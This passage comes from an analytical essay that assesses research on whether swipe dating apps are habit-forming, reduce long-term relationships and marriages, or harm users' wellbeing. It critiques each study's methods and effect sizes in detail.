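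The survey supports a distinction between frequent use and use that feels out of control. The researchers conclude that excessive swiping is "detrimental", but they surveyed people only once, so fear of ending up alone might be a cause of compulsive swiping rather than a result. They also didn't record how many matches people got or how predictably the matches came, so the survey can't connect excessive swiping with intermittent rewards.

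In *Online dating*, a survey of 1,387 Tinder users, the number of matches was among the strongest of 29 possible predictors of problematic use, along with using Tinder to relieve boredom or cope with psychological problems. This could be because matches reinforce swiping, or because people who swipe for hours collect more matches. The average score for problematic use was only 1.91 out of 5.

A recent study in *Humanities and Social Sciences Communications* seems more alarming. According to Ynetnews, an Israeli news site, the researchers gave a 20-item addiction questionnaire to 632 people in 29 countries who had used dating apps at least weekly for three months. Men averaged 3.73 out of 5 and women 3.43. Scores were higher among people who spent more hours a week on the apps, checked them more often, or had more conversations or offline meetings.

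Successful daters scored as more addicted, but meeting people offline is the purpose of a dating app, so the questionnaire may be measuring enthusiasm as well as loss of control. The researchers warned that the apps may create addiction even in people with no earlier tendency to it, but a one-time questionnaire can't establish that. They also found similar levels of excessive use on apps like Tinder and apps like Grindr, where users don't have to swipe or match. The strongest predictor was a search for validation on apps like Tinder and being able to date discreetly on apps like Grindr. The similar levels suggest that people can feel hooked without swiping or matching, which makes it harder to blame the schedule of matches.

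### How people respond to success

If a match works like a win on a slot machine, it should encourage the behaviour that produced it. Rios and colleagues could test part of this because the company they worked with changed its algorithm in May 2019. It began showing users some profiles of people who had accepted them earlier but had since stopped logging in. A right swipe on such a profile produced an instant match, and users could not tell within the next three days that the other person was inactive.

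Rios and colleagues compared 6,412 people who saw at least one inactive admirer's profile with 8,398 similar people who had inactive admirers but didn't see their profiles, for unrelated reasons such as the admirer having moved away. The first group got about 0.23 more matches per person. In the next session, each extra match made users 3.2% to 6.3% less likely to accept a given profile. The researchers suggest that people with new matches may have less time for further conversations or may feel they can be choosier.

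This is the strongest causal evidence here on what a match does to a user, and the effect is the opposite of what simple reinforcement of right swipes would produce. The critics could still be right, because a person who rejects more profiles might also swipe for longer, or open the app more often in the hope of another match. The app's limit of a few profiles a day ruled out long sessions, and the researchers included only people who logged in both before and after the change, so they could not test whether an extra match brings people back.

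Feedback about popularity has a similar effect. *Popularity Feedback and Adaptation Strategies in Online Dating* (Shi, Huang and Ramaprasad, 2025) reports two randomised experiments on a dating service. In the first, users learned how popular they were compared with others. Those who learned they were unpopular became less selective and edited their profiles more, while those who learned they were popular did the reverse. Men adapted readily, but women hardly adapted at all. In the second, users learned how popular they were without any comparison, and their behaviour did not change significantly.

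In a smaller experiment described by the psychology news site PsyPost, 66 female students played a fake dating game. Those told that all the men viewing their profile had rated them poorly became less selective.

In all three cases, people seem to have treated success and failure as information about their prospects, much as job applicants aim higher after several offers and lower after several rejections. A slot-machine player has nothing comparable to learn, because the next pull costs the same and has the same odds. Uncertain rewards therefore don't affect daters only through the kind of conditioning seen in pigeons pecking at a key. Daters may still be drawn to the app itself, since a person can adjust their standards sensibly and still check their phone too often.

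### Long runs of profiles

An endless supply of profiles might change how people choose, as well as how often they come back. *A Rejection Mind-Set* (Pronk and Denissen, 2020) reports three experiments in which single heterosexual people aged 18 to 30 accepted or rejected photographs one at a time. Across the experiments, the chance of accepting a photograph fell by 27% on average from the first photograph to the last.

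In the first experiment, 315 people in an online panel judged photographs of either 45 or 90 strangers they would never meet. Acceptance fell by 29%, mostly within the first 13 photographs, and the length of the series made no consistent difference. In the second, 158 participants, recruited mainly at a Dutch university, judged each other's pictures and received their matches' email addresses. Acceptance again fell by 29%, but it held fairly steady for about 30 photographs before dropping. Women's chance of a match fell by 70% over the series, while men's did not fall significantly.

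In the third experiment, 305 people answered questions after every ten photographs. Only women became more likely to reject photographs as the series went on. Participants also grew less satisfied with the pictures and more pessimistic about their own chances of being accepted, and these two changes statistically accounted for the rise in rejections.

The photographs came in random order, so the decline wasn't due to the best ones coming first, as they might on a real app. Some of the decline may be ordinary learning, particularly in the first experiment, because nobody knows after one photograph how attractive the rest will be. But Pronk and Denissen also found that people who rejected more were less satisfied with those they accepted, which makes it unlikely that they were simply choosing better.

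The number of profiles may not be the cause, despite the paper's subtitle, *Choice Overload in Online Dating*. When the researchers separated the number of photographs a person had seen from the number they had already rejected, only earlier rejections made further rejection more likely. They advise caution because the two numbers are closely related. If the result is right, an app could show people fewer profiles and still make them more likely to reject the next one, as long as most were unsuitable. The order of profiles also matters, so Tinder's paid promotion has some real value to the buyer.

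The experiments are awkward for premise 2 because participants became less satisfied and more pessimistic as they went through the photographs, which would give most people a reason to stop. Slot machines are supposed to keep people playing despite disappointment, but the researchers fixed the number of photographs in advance, so we don't know whether participants would have stopped or continued.

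Experiments on choice overload, the idea that too many options make people less happy with what they choose, have had mixed results. In a study described by the University of Wisconsin–Madison, Toma and D'Angelo had 152 students pick a potential partner from either 6 or 24 profiles. A week later, those who chose from 24 were less satisfied and more likely to change their minds. Students who chose from 24 and could reverse their choice were the least satisfied. Thomas, Binder and Matthes found in an experiment with 248 adults that a larger supply of potential partners made people more afraid of being single (*The agony of partner choice*, 2022).

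In newer experiments, by contrast, people who saw more profiles felt more compatible with the person they picked and more motivated to pursue a date, according to PsyPost's *More choices on dating apps actually increase commitment, new study suggests*. The researchers found no sign that participants became overly picky, and no effect on fear of being single. Their second experiment had 342 participants, all single and using dating apps at the time, so it is probably closer to real swiping than a test on students. The safest reading is that more choice can help or hurt, depending on how people search and what they are asked to do with the options. Tinder's large supply of profiles is therefore not enough reason to assume that its users are less satisfied.

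### "Addictive" or "habit-forming"

Hronis lists six signs of an unhealthy relationship with a dating app:

- it dominates a person's thoughts
- it changes their mood
- they use it more and more over time
- they are distressed when they can't use it
- it damages other parts of their life
- they go back to it after trying to stop

She adds that no diagnosis of dating app addiction exists. In-Mind's *Internet, dating, addiction*, an essay by researchers, also treats "addiction" as a lay term here. Thomas and colleagues prefer to speak of compulsive use, and say most researchers criticise applying the language of addiction to problematic behaviours like this one.

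Some users report several of these signs. But researchers would need to follow users over time to show that use escalates or that people relapse, and they would need to change an app's design to show that the design is responsible. In *Problematic Online Dating*, Thomas, Dörfler and colleagues reviewed 29 papers published between 2009 and 2024 and called for more experiments, more longitudinal studies and better scales. "Addictive" may describe the experience of a minority of users, but current evidence doesn't establish that it describes swipe apps themselves.

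"Habit-forming" is a weaker claim. A habit is something a person does in response to a cue, such as boredom or a buzzing phone, without deciding to each time. Opening an app nineteen times a day for a minute and a half each time looks like habit, and so does logging in over more of the day once the app is on a person's phone. The term fits regular users, but most people in the German survey were not regular enough users for it to apply. The most likely cause of the habit is that the phone is always within reach. Intermittent matches may strengthen it, but no study here isolates their effect.

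Habitual use can be intended. Bonilla-Zorita and colleagues had accurate daily figures for how long their participants spent on the apps. If they had also asked participants each morning how long they planned to spend, they could have compared planned use with actual use.

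## Whether swipe apps draw people away from long-term relationships

Premise 3 is that using swipe apps draws people away from their long-term goals. Someone can still be single after a year on Tinder for several reasons, and the app is to blame for only some of them, so such cases don't necessarily support the premise.

### Four people who are still single

Suppose Farah, George, Hana and Ivan join a swipe app in the same week, and all are single a year later. Farah wants a husband and would have found one without the app, but she never does. George also wants to marry, and does, but three years later than he would have without the app. Hana joined to find a long-term partner, but she discovered casual dating through the app and after a few months stopped looking for anything else. Ivan wanted casual dates from the start and has had many.

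Farah has not reached her goal, George reached his late, Hana's has shifted, and Ivan never had the goal that critics have in mind. Farah and George fit the second part of the harm pattern more clearly than Hana does, because Farah didn't get something she still wanted and George had to wait for it. Hana may have discovered what she really likes, or she may wish at forty that she had kept looking.

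All four would give the same answer to a survey question about relationship status. To tell them apart, researchers would need to know what each person wanted at the start, what they wanted later, and what would have happened to them without the app. No study here covers all three, so the evidence on premise 3 comes from separate studies of motives and outcomes.

### What people want from the apps

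Many people use swipe apps for reasons other than finding a long-term partner. For *Exploring the interplay between tinder use, general self-esteem, and sexual self-esteem*, Schmid, Lauriola and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,476 current and former Tinder users aged 18 to 30, mostly from Switzerland and Italy. Participants rated 46 possible reasons for using the app from 1 to 5. An easy way to meet someone ranked first, with an average rating of 4.0, followed by passing the time (3.9). Contacting a possible future romantic partner ranked tenth (3.4).

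The ranking probably makes love look less important than it is. An average of 3.4 is above the midpoint, and people looking for a spouse also want an easy way to meet someone. About 80% of the users had met a match in person, and just under half of the women and 40% of the men had had a one-night stand with one. About two-thirds of the users had stopped using Tinder and were describing their motives from memory, and someone whose search for a partner failed may prefer to remember the app as a way to pass the time.

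Love ranks higher as a motive in interview studies. *People use dating apps for more than just love or hookups* (Dolan, 2025) describes a synthesis of 21 studies in which people explained their motives in their own words. The search for a romantic relationship was the most common of eight themes and came up in nearly every study. The researchers counted studies rather than people, so the synthesis doesn't show how many users have this motive. Other users had joined out of curiosity, to get over a break-up or because their friends had. Older adults were more likely to want companionship than sex or a boost to their self-esteem.

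The researchers also suggested that future studies should follow how motives change. Their example was someone who joins to find a partner and later uses the app to build confidence, which would be a goal shift.

*Do young dating app users and non-users differ in mating orientations?* (Barrada, Castro and colleagues, 2021) comes closer to answering the question. It reports a survey of 902 single students at a Spanish university, which measured interest in casual sex and interest in a lasting relationship on separate scales because a person can want both. Students with more interest in casual sex tended to have less interest in a lasting relationship, but the correlations were modest, between −0.13 and −0.35.

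About a fifth of the students had used a dating app in the previous three months. After adjusting for age, gender and sexual orientation, Barrada and colleagues found that these users scored 0.73 standard deviations higher than the other students on casual sexual behaviour in the past year, 0.44 higher on approval of casual sex and 0.39 higher on desire for it. They scored 0.10 standard deviations lower on interest in a lasting relationship, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.26 lower to 0.07 higher. That gap is about one point on a scale from 7 to 49, on which the average student scored about 36. Any difference in long-term interest is therefore likely to be small.

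This undermines the stereotype that app users don't want relationships, but it doesn't show that the apps have no effect on people's goals. People who join a dating app might well start out keener than average to find a partner. If the apps then reduced that interest to the same level as everyone else's, a one-time survey would find no difference. The researchers also left out students in relationships, so the sample excluded any user who had joined to find a partner and succeeded. That would make the remaining users look less interested in long-term relationships than the people who originally signed up. These two problems bias the comparison in opposite directions, and the survey can't show how large either one is.

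### Couples who met online

The apps' defenders can point to the many couples who met online. *The Impact of Dating Apps on Young Adults* (Büyükeren, Makarin and Xiong, 2026) reports that the share of US heterosexual couples who met online has quadrupled since the early 2000s and had passed 40% by 2021. Online is now the most common way for couples to meet.

So swipe apps clearly don't prevent relationships altogether, although the figure also covers older dating websites. But that figure is a share of the couples that formed, so it can rise while the number of couples falls. Suppose a town produces 100 new couples a year, of whom 10 met online, and a decade later it produces 80, of whom 40 met online. The online share has risen from 10% to 50%, but there are 20 fewer new couples a year. Some of the people in those 40 couples would also have met a partner at work or through friends without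 the apps.

The three surveys that Ershov and colleagues cite disagree about how good these relationships are. Cacioppo and colleagues (2013) found that marriages that began online were less likely to end in divorce, Potarca (2020) found no difference in reported quality, and Sharabi and Dorrance-Hall (2024) found that online daters were less satisfied with their marriages. Three surveys of different people are too few to establish that relationships got worse when swiping replaced long questionnaires. People who marry someone they met online may also differ from other couples in age, income or how long they have been together. To find out whether the apps themselves affect relationships, researchers need to compare people who had more exposure to them with similar people who had less.

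### Tinder's launch on American campuses

Büyükeren and colleagues could make such a comparison because Tinder's early marketing promoted the app through fraternities and sororities, social clubs that about a tenth of the students in their data belonged to. One executive toured the country, asking women at sorority meetings to install Tinder and then visiting the corresponding fraternity, whose members opened the app and saw women they knew. At Tufts University, a Tinder representative organised parties that were open only to people who had downloaded the app. In 2013 he estimated that 80% of fraternity and sorority members used it, while 40% of all undergraduates had downloaded it.

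The researchers combined this history with a national health survey of about 1.1 million full-time undergraduates at some 500 colleges between 2008 and 2019. They treated the summer of 2013 as Tinder's full launch, because the company added swiping that May and released an Android version in July. Before the launch, members had about 2 sexual partners a year and other students about 1.4, so the researchers measured how much that gap grew, using difference-in-differences as Jung and colleagues did for the dating website's mobile app. They also compared students at the same college in the same semester, to remove the effect of anything that affected a whole campus equally, such as a change in its drinking rules.

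| Outcome | Change for members, relative to other students | Average, all students |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual partners in the past year | +0.22 | 1.5 |
| Had sex in the past year | +3.1 points | 67% |
| In a relationship | +0.4 points (not significant) | 47% |
| Living with a partner | −0.3 points (not significant) | 11% |
| Sexually assaulted in the past year | +1.9 points | 8.7% |
| Chlamydia in the past year | +0.6 points | 1.3% |
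| Ever tested for HIV | +1.6 points | 26% |
| Severely depressed in the past month | −1.0 point | 19% |

The relationship figures are not significant, but they are informative because the sample was so large. The 95% confidence interval for being in a relationship runs from about 0.4 points lower to 1.2 points higher. Members had more sexual partners, but they were not noticeably less likely to have a steady partner, and they were no more likely to report an abusive or difficult relationship. If Tinder had made many members give up on relationships, the share in a relationship should have fallen.

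The relationships could still have become shorter. The survey recorded whether a student was in a relationship at the time, so two six-month relationships would look much the same as one that lasted a year. The researchers set out to test models by the economists Antler, Bird and Fershtman, in which people who can search more easily spend less time with each partner and date more people before marrying. This would delay marriage, which might be worthwhile if they ended up with someone better, but the survey covered people only while they were in college, so it can't show when or whom they married.

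### Effects on other students

The researchers also compared whole colleges, because students outside fraternities and sororities could join Tinder too. After the launch, these students became more likely to live with a partner at colleges with many fraternity and sorority members than similar students at colleges with few. The figures imply that, across all students, a college with the average share of members would see about half a percentage point more students living with a partner than a college with none. The researchers give a larger figure, 2.1 points, for an increase in a college's Tinder use from the 25th percentile to the median. But they calculate that this increase would correspond to membership rising from zero to 47% of students, which is close to the highest share in their data.

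One possible explanation is that members already met people at parties, so Tinder mainly gave them more casual partners, while it introduced other students to people they would not otherwise have met. But the comparison between colleges is less reliable than the one within them, because anything else that changed after 2013 at colleges with many fraternities, such as local rents, could also have affected how many students moved in together.

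Some of the health results also differ for the student body as a whole. Chlamydia and HIV testing rose at the more exposed colleges, but the rise in sexual assault and the improvement in mental health were not statistically significant.

### Assaults, infections and mental health

The most serious harm in the study is the rise in reported assaults among members, which equals a little over a fifth of the average rate. Members also became more likely to say that an assault had hurt their academic work. The question covered any assault in the past year, so the figures don't show how many of the attackers were Tinder matches. If members became more willing than other students to report assaults in those years, that would also raise the estimate. But the survey was anonymous, and the gap between members and other students began to widen only after Tinder's launch.

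More testing probably explains part of the rise in chlamydia diagnoses, and more sexual partners would explain the rest.

Members' mental health improved slightly, by 0.03 standard deviations on an index of ten problems such as loneliness, anxiety and severe depression. The improvement was clearer among women and stronger when the researchers left out students who had reported an assault. It did not shrink when they accounted for sexual activity. The researchers suggest that attention from matches may have improved members' self-image, which is plausible, but they did not measure it directly.

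### How much weight the campus results can bear

All of these changes are modest. In *No, this study didn't show Tinder led to Chad harems*, the blogger nuancepill points out that an increase of 0.22 partners among a tenth of students comes to only about 0.02 across all students. The blogger also concludes that the increase did not come at the expense of relationships, which fits the figures for members. The claim that other students were seemingly unaffected is harder to accept, because their sexual activity and cohabitation both increased in the comparison between colleges.

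The main threat to the results is that something else may have changed around 2013 that affected members more than other students on the same campus. Colleges were cracking down on some fraternities in those years, for instance, but the results held when the researchers excluded colleges where membership had fallen. They also held when the comparison group came only from campuses with hardly any members, where few students would have started using the app through a friend in a fraternity. The results for later years may partly reflect the effect of Bumble, which copied Tinder's campus strategy.

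The researchers had no record of which students used Tinder, so their estimates are averages over members who did and did not use it. If membership raised adoption by 40 percentage points, as the Tufts estimate suggests, the effect on someone who took up the app would be about two and a half times as large as these averages. The lower end of the interval for relationships would then be a fall of about one percentage point, which is still small.

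### App use and marriage in US counties

Ershov and colleagues reached a more worrying result for the United States. They used panels of phone users to estimate how often people in each county opened dating apps in 2017–2019, 2022 and 2023, and compared these estimates with the number of marriages and divorces registered there the following year.

Comparing counties directly could mislead, because a county with many single people may have heavy app use and few marriages even if the apps have no effect on marriage. The researchers therefore used an instrumental variable, something that affects app use in a county but has no other influence on marriages there. Their variable was app use in other counties 20 to 100 kilometres away. The apps show people profiles from up to 160 kilometres away, so when more people join in one county, the apps become more useful in nearby counties.

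In its simplest form, the estimate is a ratio:

(change in local marriages when nearby app use rises) / (change in local app use when nearby app use rises).

If local app use rose by 2% and local marriages fell by 0.8% when nearby app use rose by 10%, the estimate would be −0.8/2, or a 0.4% fall in marriages for each 1% rise in local app use. The researchers actually estimated that each 1% rise reduces marriages by 0.40% and divorces by 0.33%. Their explanation for the fall in marriages resembles the economists' prediction about students. When people can easily see more candidates, they have more reason to keep looking instead of settling for the person they have met.

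One weakness of the result is that the instrument may be too weak. A small error in the bottom of the ratio can change the estimate a lot. In the example, the estimate would double if the true rise in local app use were 1% instead of 2%. One standard measure of an instrument's strength was 2.6 for marriages, and a common rule of thumb is that it should be at least 10. Other tests were more favourable, and using counties farther away gave a stronger instrument and results in the same direction. Without the instrument, there was no significant link between app use and marriages.

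The instrument might also affect marriages in other ways. Counties 50 kilometres apart often share employers, house prices and changes in religious practice, all of which could influence both app use and weddings. When the researchers replaced nearby counties with random ones, they found no effect. This makes a statistical accident less likely, but random counties don't share a local economy, so the test can't rule out that shared local conditions explain the result.

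The fall in divorces adds to the doubt. Ershov and colleagues suggest that fewer marriages mean fewer divorces, which must be true in the long run. But most couples who divorce in a given year married years earlier, so a recent fall in marriages would take time to reduce divorces. App use might have been reducing marriages in the same counties for years, or the marriages that still happen might be better. Another factor, such as rising housing costs, could also be making people slower both to marry and to separate.

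The size of the effect is also hard to believe, because doubling app use would cut marriages by about a quarter if the estimate held for large changes. The direction of the result is more credible than the 0.40% figure.

Even if the estimate is right, it doesn't separate people who never marry from people who marry later. The researchers looked one year ahead because an earlier survey had found that the typical time until marriage was one to two years. A marriage delayed from 2019 to 2022 would count as missing in the first year. To tell the two groups apart, the researchers would need to follow the same people into middle age.

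### Where the apps seem to increase marriage

Apps aimed at LGBTQ+ people had the opposite effect. A 1% increase in their use raised a county's marriages by about 0.009%. The effect is tiny partly because these apps have far fewer users. Ershov and colleagues argue that such apps make a bigger difference to people who would otherwise have few ways to meet a partner, particularly outside large cities. The gay and bisexual men in some of the interview studies Dolan describes valued the apps for a similar reason, since approaching a stranger in a bar can be dangerous when they don't know his sexuality.

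This resembles the rise in cohabitation among students outside fraternities and sororities. In both cases, the apps may have helped most where people had fewer other ways to meet. Neither study tested this directly, but it would explain why an app increased the number of couples in one group but not in another.

The results for sexually transmitted infections also depend on who uses the apps. For the average county, a 1% increase in app use reduced gonorrhoea by 0.84% and had no significant effect on chlamydia or syphilis. But use by younger people and use of LGBTQ+ apps increased infections. So the rise in chlamydia among college students doesn't necessarily conflict with the county averages, which include many older people.

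### Single students in Bergen

Erevik, Kristensen and colleagues (2020), in *Tinder Use and Romantic Relationship Formations*, followed individuals instead. In autumn 2015 they surveyed 5,253 single students in Bergen, Norway, of whom 36% used Tinder. A year later they asked the same students whether they were in a relationship, and just under half replied.

Tinder users were more likely than non-users to have found a partner, with an odds ratio of 1.31 (95% confidence interval 1.06 to 1.62). This means that users' odds of having found a partner, or the chance that they had divided by the chance that they hadn't, were 1.31 times those of non-users. If 20% of non-users had found partners, for example, about 25% of users would have.

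But the users were also more outgoing and drank more, and both might help a student find a partner with or without an app. When Erevik and colleagues adjusted for personality, alcohol and drug use, mental health and demographics, the ratio fell to 1.08, with an interval from 0.85 to 1.35. In the example, that would be about 21% of users (with a plausible range from 17% to 25%) against 20% of non-users. Adjusting for extroversion alone made the difference non-significant.

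The study therefore doesn't support the idea that Tinder stops students from finding partners within a year, though it can't rule out a modest effect in either direction. Three features of the study may have made Tinder look less helpful than it was. The researchers excluded students who weren't single in autumn 2015, including any who had already found a partner through the app. If Tinder leads to more dates in bars, adjusting for alcohol removes part of its real effect. And some students counted as users may have barely opened the app, because the survey only asked which social media sites and apps they used.

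The researchers also did not ask why people used Tinder or how much they wanted a relationship, and this omission could make the app look better than it is. Students who were trying hard to find a partner may have been more likely both to join Tinder and to find someone elsewhere. The researchers did not ask whether the new couples had met on Tinder either, so some of the users' success may have had nothing to do with it.

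The high dropout rate may be less of a problem than it looks. Many students had graduated and lost the email address the researchers sent the second survey to. Those who replied were similar to those who didn't in almost every respect, including how many used Tinder. But nobody knows whether the two groups were equally likely to have found a partner.

### Why the results differ

| Group | Comparison | Result for relationships |
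|---|---|---|
| Fraternity and sorority members | Other students at the same college | No clear change |
| Other US students | Similar students at colleges with fewer members | More living with a partner |
| US counties, all dating apps | 1% more app use | 0.40% fewer marriages |
| US counties, LGBTQ+ apps | 1% more app use | 0.009% more marriages |
| Single students in Bergen | Students who did not use Tinder | No clear difference after adjustment |

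Part of the disagreement may come from what the researchers counted, since couples can be together for years before they marry. If the apps make people try more partners before settling down, the number of people in relationships at any moment could stay the same while fewer marry in a given year. Delay would fit all three studies better than a widespread loss of interest in relationships. People in Pronk and Denissen's experiments also became more likely to reject photographs as they saw more of them, which might slow their search for a partner.

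The studies also differ in whether they can detect losses among people who don't use the apps. If an app helps its users find partners but takes those partners away from non-users, a comparison of the two groups in Bergen would make the app look helpful, even if the city ended up with no more couples than before. Counting all the marriages in a county avoids this mistake, as does comparing whole colleges. The county study found fewer marriages, while the college comparison found more people living together. The American students were mostly in their late teens and early twenties, but age alone doesn't explain the contrast, because Ershov and colleagues found that use by people under 35 and by people over 35 reduced marriages by about the same amount.

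None of these researchers measured the effect of designing an app for engagement. Büyükeren and colleagues studied the arrival of Tinder, and so the effect of having access to it. Erevik and colleagues compared people who used Tinder with people who did not. Ershov and colleagues studied how much people used the apps, but more sessions in a county can mean more users as well as heavier use by each one. If marriages fell because searching became easier, a good dating app could have caused the same fall even if its company had never tried to increase return visits.

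Two of Ershov and colleagues' comparisons bear more directly on the effect of app design. Between 2002 and 2013, before swipe apps took over, more use of dating websites had no clear effect on marriages overall, and use by people under 35 increased them. The later fall could be due to swiping, but it could also be due to dating's move to phones, younger users, or the different data the researchers had to use for the two periods.

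They also compared casual apps with those marketed to people who want a relationship. The two had almost the same effect, with a 1% increase in use reducing marriages by 0.16% for casual apps and 0.18% for relationship apps. If casual apps were changing what people wanted, they should have reduced marriages more. The instrument is too weak to detect a small difference between the two kinds, and both may share the feature that reduces marriages. But the comparison gives no evidence that casual apps reduce marriages by changing what people want.

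## Whether swipe apps lower wellbeing

Premise 4 is that swipe apps leave their users worse off. Surveys mostly find that people who use dating apps are somewhat more distressed than people who don't. The apps may cause some of this distress, but some or all of the gap could be a selection effect.

### Users compared with non-users

A meta-analysis led by Liesel Sharabi, who directs the Relationships and Technology Lab at Arizona State University, combined 23 studies covering 26,068 people. Dating app users reported more depression, anxiety and loneliness than non-users, according to Germain's BBC article *Are you stuck in the dating app burnout cycle?* (2026). *Dating apps are wearing users down with classic burnout symptoms* (2026) reports that the researchers called the link "modest" and warned that one-time surveys can't show what caused it. Results varied a good deal from study to study.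 The gap between users and non-users did not differ significantly by type of platform, relationship status, sexual orientation or culture, but with only 23 studies, the researchers could have missed some real differences.

*The Mental Health and Well-Being Outcomes of Swiping-Based Dating App Use*, a preprint, combines 27 studies of 21,263 people. It reports each association as *g*, the difference between two groups' averages in standard deviations. The largest were 0.44 for behavioural dysregulation (roughly, trouble controlling what one does) and 0.32 for body image. The association with emotional distress was weaker, and the one with general wellbeing, the outcome closest to premise 4, was small and not statistically significant.

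Suppose that body image scores follow a bell curve with the same spread among users and non-users. With a *g* of 0.32, a randomly chosen user would have a worse body image than a randomly chosen non-user about 59% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no gap. The difference looks bigger among people with the worst scores. If 20% of non-users had a body image poor enough to worry a doctor, about 30% of users would. The same result could accurately be described as a small difference or as a 50% increase in serious cases.

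Western Sydney University's *New study links swipe-based dating apps to poor mental health* summarises a survey of 437 Australians. It reports that current swipe-app users were two and a half times as likely as non-users to have psychological distress, and twice as likely to have probable depression. These figures probably compare odds rather than probabilities, because the survey paper, *Swipe-based dating applications use and its association with mental health outcomes*, estimated odds ratios. If 20% of non-users were distressed, odds two and a half times as high would mean about 38% of users were distressed, not 50%.

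That is still a large gap. Yet 40% of current and past users in the same survey felt that the apps had improved their self-esteem. Both findings could be right, since a person may be more distressed than the average non-user before installing Tinder and still gain a little self-esteem from using it. Users may also be wrong about what the app did for them.

*Dating apps and their relationship with body image, mental health and wellbeing* (Bowman, Drummond and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 45 studies. Significant harm to body image was found in 19 of 22 studies, and significant harm to mental health and wellbeing in 14 of 29, which makes the evidence on mental health and wellbeing look evenly split.

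However, a study that finds no significant gap may be too small to detect one. If the true gap were a quarter of a standard deviation, a survey of 100 users and 100 non-users would detect it only about 40% of the time. Fourteen out of 29 is therefore roughly what we should expect if there is a modest gap everywhere and many of the surveys are small, or if the gap exists in some groups and not in others.

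The body image result is more consistent, and the apps do ask people to judge one another largely by photographs. But someone who worries about their looks might also use an app more, for reassurance. The evidence on women is thinner, because 44% of the studies included only men and 7% only women, according to PsyPost's *Are dating apps affecting your body image?*

Reviewers often describe these findings in causal language. Bowman and colleagues refer to the "negative impact" of dating apps, and the preprint has "outcomes" in its title. Cela and Wood's 2026 paper in *Communications Psychology*, which appears to be the published version of the preprint, instead uses the more accurate "correlates" in its title.

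### Groups that differ from the average

Some surveys find no clear gap in wellbeing between users and non-users. Among men who have sex with men in Thai cities, *Dating Application Use and Its Relationship with Mental Health Outcomes* found the same average distress score (1.6) for current users, former users and those who had never used a dating app. Depression scores were slightly higher among current users (6.7) than among those who had never used one (5.8), but the difference could easily be due to chance.

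*Depathologizing Queer Adults' Dating App Use in Canada* found that people who used the apps more intensely had no more symptoms of depression or anxiety than lighter users, and reported greater life satisfaction and self-esteem. Nearly half of the 248 participants had ever been diagnosed with depression, so the group was not unusually healthy. The apps may help people more when they have few other ways to meet a partner, which is consistent with the marriage figures for LGBTQ+ apps. Alternatively, people who are already confident and content may date more.

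Teenagers seem to be at the other extreme. *Dating app use and depression symptoms in adolescents* examined 11,530 young Americans with an average age of 15. The 0.9% who had ever used a dating app, about a hundred teenagers, had more symptoms of depression, with a standardised difference of 0.42 (95% confidence interval 0.08 to 0.76). The interval is wide because the group is so small. The main apps are for adults, so most of these teenagers probably lied about their age to join. Those who did may well differ from their classmates in family life, friendships and much else that affects depression.

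### Burnout over twelve weeks

Studies that follow people over time can show whether their wellbeing declines while they use the apps. *Burnt out and still single* (Sharabi, Von Feldt and Ha, 2026) surveyed single, active dating app users four times over twelve weeks. It began with 493 people, and the final sample was 190.

The researchers were studying burnout, a concept from research on stressful jobs that combines emotional exhaustion, inefficacy (the feeling that nothing one does will work) and depersonalisation. Sharabi told Germain that depersonalisation on a dating app means that profiles blend together and conversations no longer feel human. Over the twelve weeks, users grew more exhausted and felt less effective.

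An app could produce a gradual decline like this by hiding rejections. In-Mind points out that users see a match at once but never see who turned them down. They have to accept many profiles and wait before they can infer that they are doing badly.

But the study had no group of non-users, so it can't show how much of the change was due to the apps. Looking for a partner can be exhausting without an app, and the researchers might have found the same rise if they had also followed single people who were going to parties and asking friends for introductions. Sharabi told Germain that dating "has always kind of sucked" and that it is easy to blame the technology, but also argued that the apps make it worse in specific ways.

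Studies of single people on dating apps also leave out anyone who has found a partner. Germain notes that people still on an app haven't found what they are looking for, unless they only want hookups. Suppose 100 users start with an average exhaustion score of 3 out of 7. Forty find partners, and their average falls to 2. The other 60 stay single, and their average rises to 3.5. A study that kept only those 60 would report rising exhaustion, although the average for all 100 would have fallen to 2.9.

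The bias could also make the apps look better than they are, if the most exhausted users deleted them and ignored the later surveys. About 60% of the original participants are missing from the final sample, so the bias could be large in either direction. To measure the average effect of using an app, the researchers would have needed to keep surveying people after they left it. The results are more informative about people who keep looking without success.

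Participants who were more depressed, anxious or lonely reported more exhaustion and inefficacy. The researchers suggest that the apps may worsen the difficulties of people who already find it hard to start relationships. Sharabi told Germain that the apps could in theory be a lifeline for those people instead. But tiredness and feelings of worthlessness are common symptoms of depression, so depressed people would probably score higher on burnout in a choir or an evening class too. The right comparison is with equally depressed people who are not on the apps.

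Problematic use predicted more exhaustion and less inefficacy, so people who had trouble controlling their use were more tired but felt more successful. Perhaps they used the apps so much because they were getting dates. The survey of people in 29 countries likewise found higher addiction scores among those who had more offline meetings.

Burnout from dating apps is also narrower than low wellbeing. A person can be sick of Hinge but enjoy the rest of their life, and deleting the app may be enough to end the burnout. But Sharabi says many people keep "cycling on and off", so their relief may not last.

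### Six definitions of a problem

Surveys of problematic use may be better suited to finding harm because they look for people whose use has gone wrong, but researchers don't agree on what counts as problematic. Thomas and colleagues reviewed 29 papers and found six definitions, and some papers used more than one.

| What researchers treated as the problem | Papers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Using an app for certain motives | 10 | To raise one's self-esteem |
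| Behavioural addiction | 9 | Trying to cut down and failing |
| Particular activities or experiences | 9 | Excessive swiping |
| Compulsive use | 6 | Finding it difficult to stop |
| Wrong balance of online and offline contact | 4 | Feeling more confident online than in person |
| Any use, or frequent use | 4 | Having ever used an app |

Some of these definitions conflict. Researchers in one paper counted chatting with many people at once as a problem, while those in another counted having fewer matches than other users. Some researchers worried that people preferred talking online, and others that they met in person too soon. In a few papers, researchers linked harm to using the apps for their intended purpose of looking for sex or a relationship.

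An average across such papers is hard to interpret. If it showed that "problematic users" were more depressed, we wouldn't know whether the problem was swiping for too long, meeting strangers too quickly or wanting a boyfriend.

### Questions that include the harm

The most widely used questionnaires are also flawed because they measure app use partly through questions about life problems. The Problematic Tinder Use Scale, for instance, has one item for each of the six components of a standard model of addiction, including conflict, which means that use causes trouble elsewhere in life. Researchers studying Grindr adapted a similar Facebook scale, which includes a question about whether people have used the site so much that it has had "a negative impact on your job/studies". Another scale includes a question about use "to forget about personal problems".

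Suppose Julia and Karim both swipe for an hour a day. Julia is content, while Karim has lost his job and is depressed. A researcher asks them how often they use Tinder to forget about personal problems. Julia answers "never" because she has none to forget, and Karim answers "often". Karim therefore gets a higher score for problematic use, although he uses the app as much as she does. If the researcher compares such scores with a measure of depression, the two will be correlated even if Tinder has no effect on anyone.

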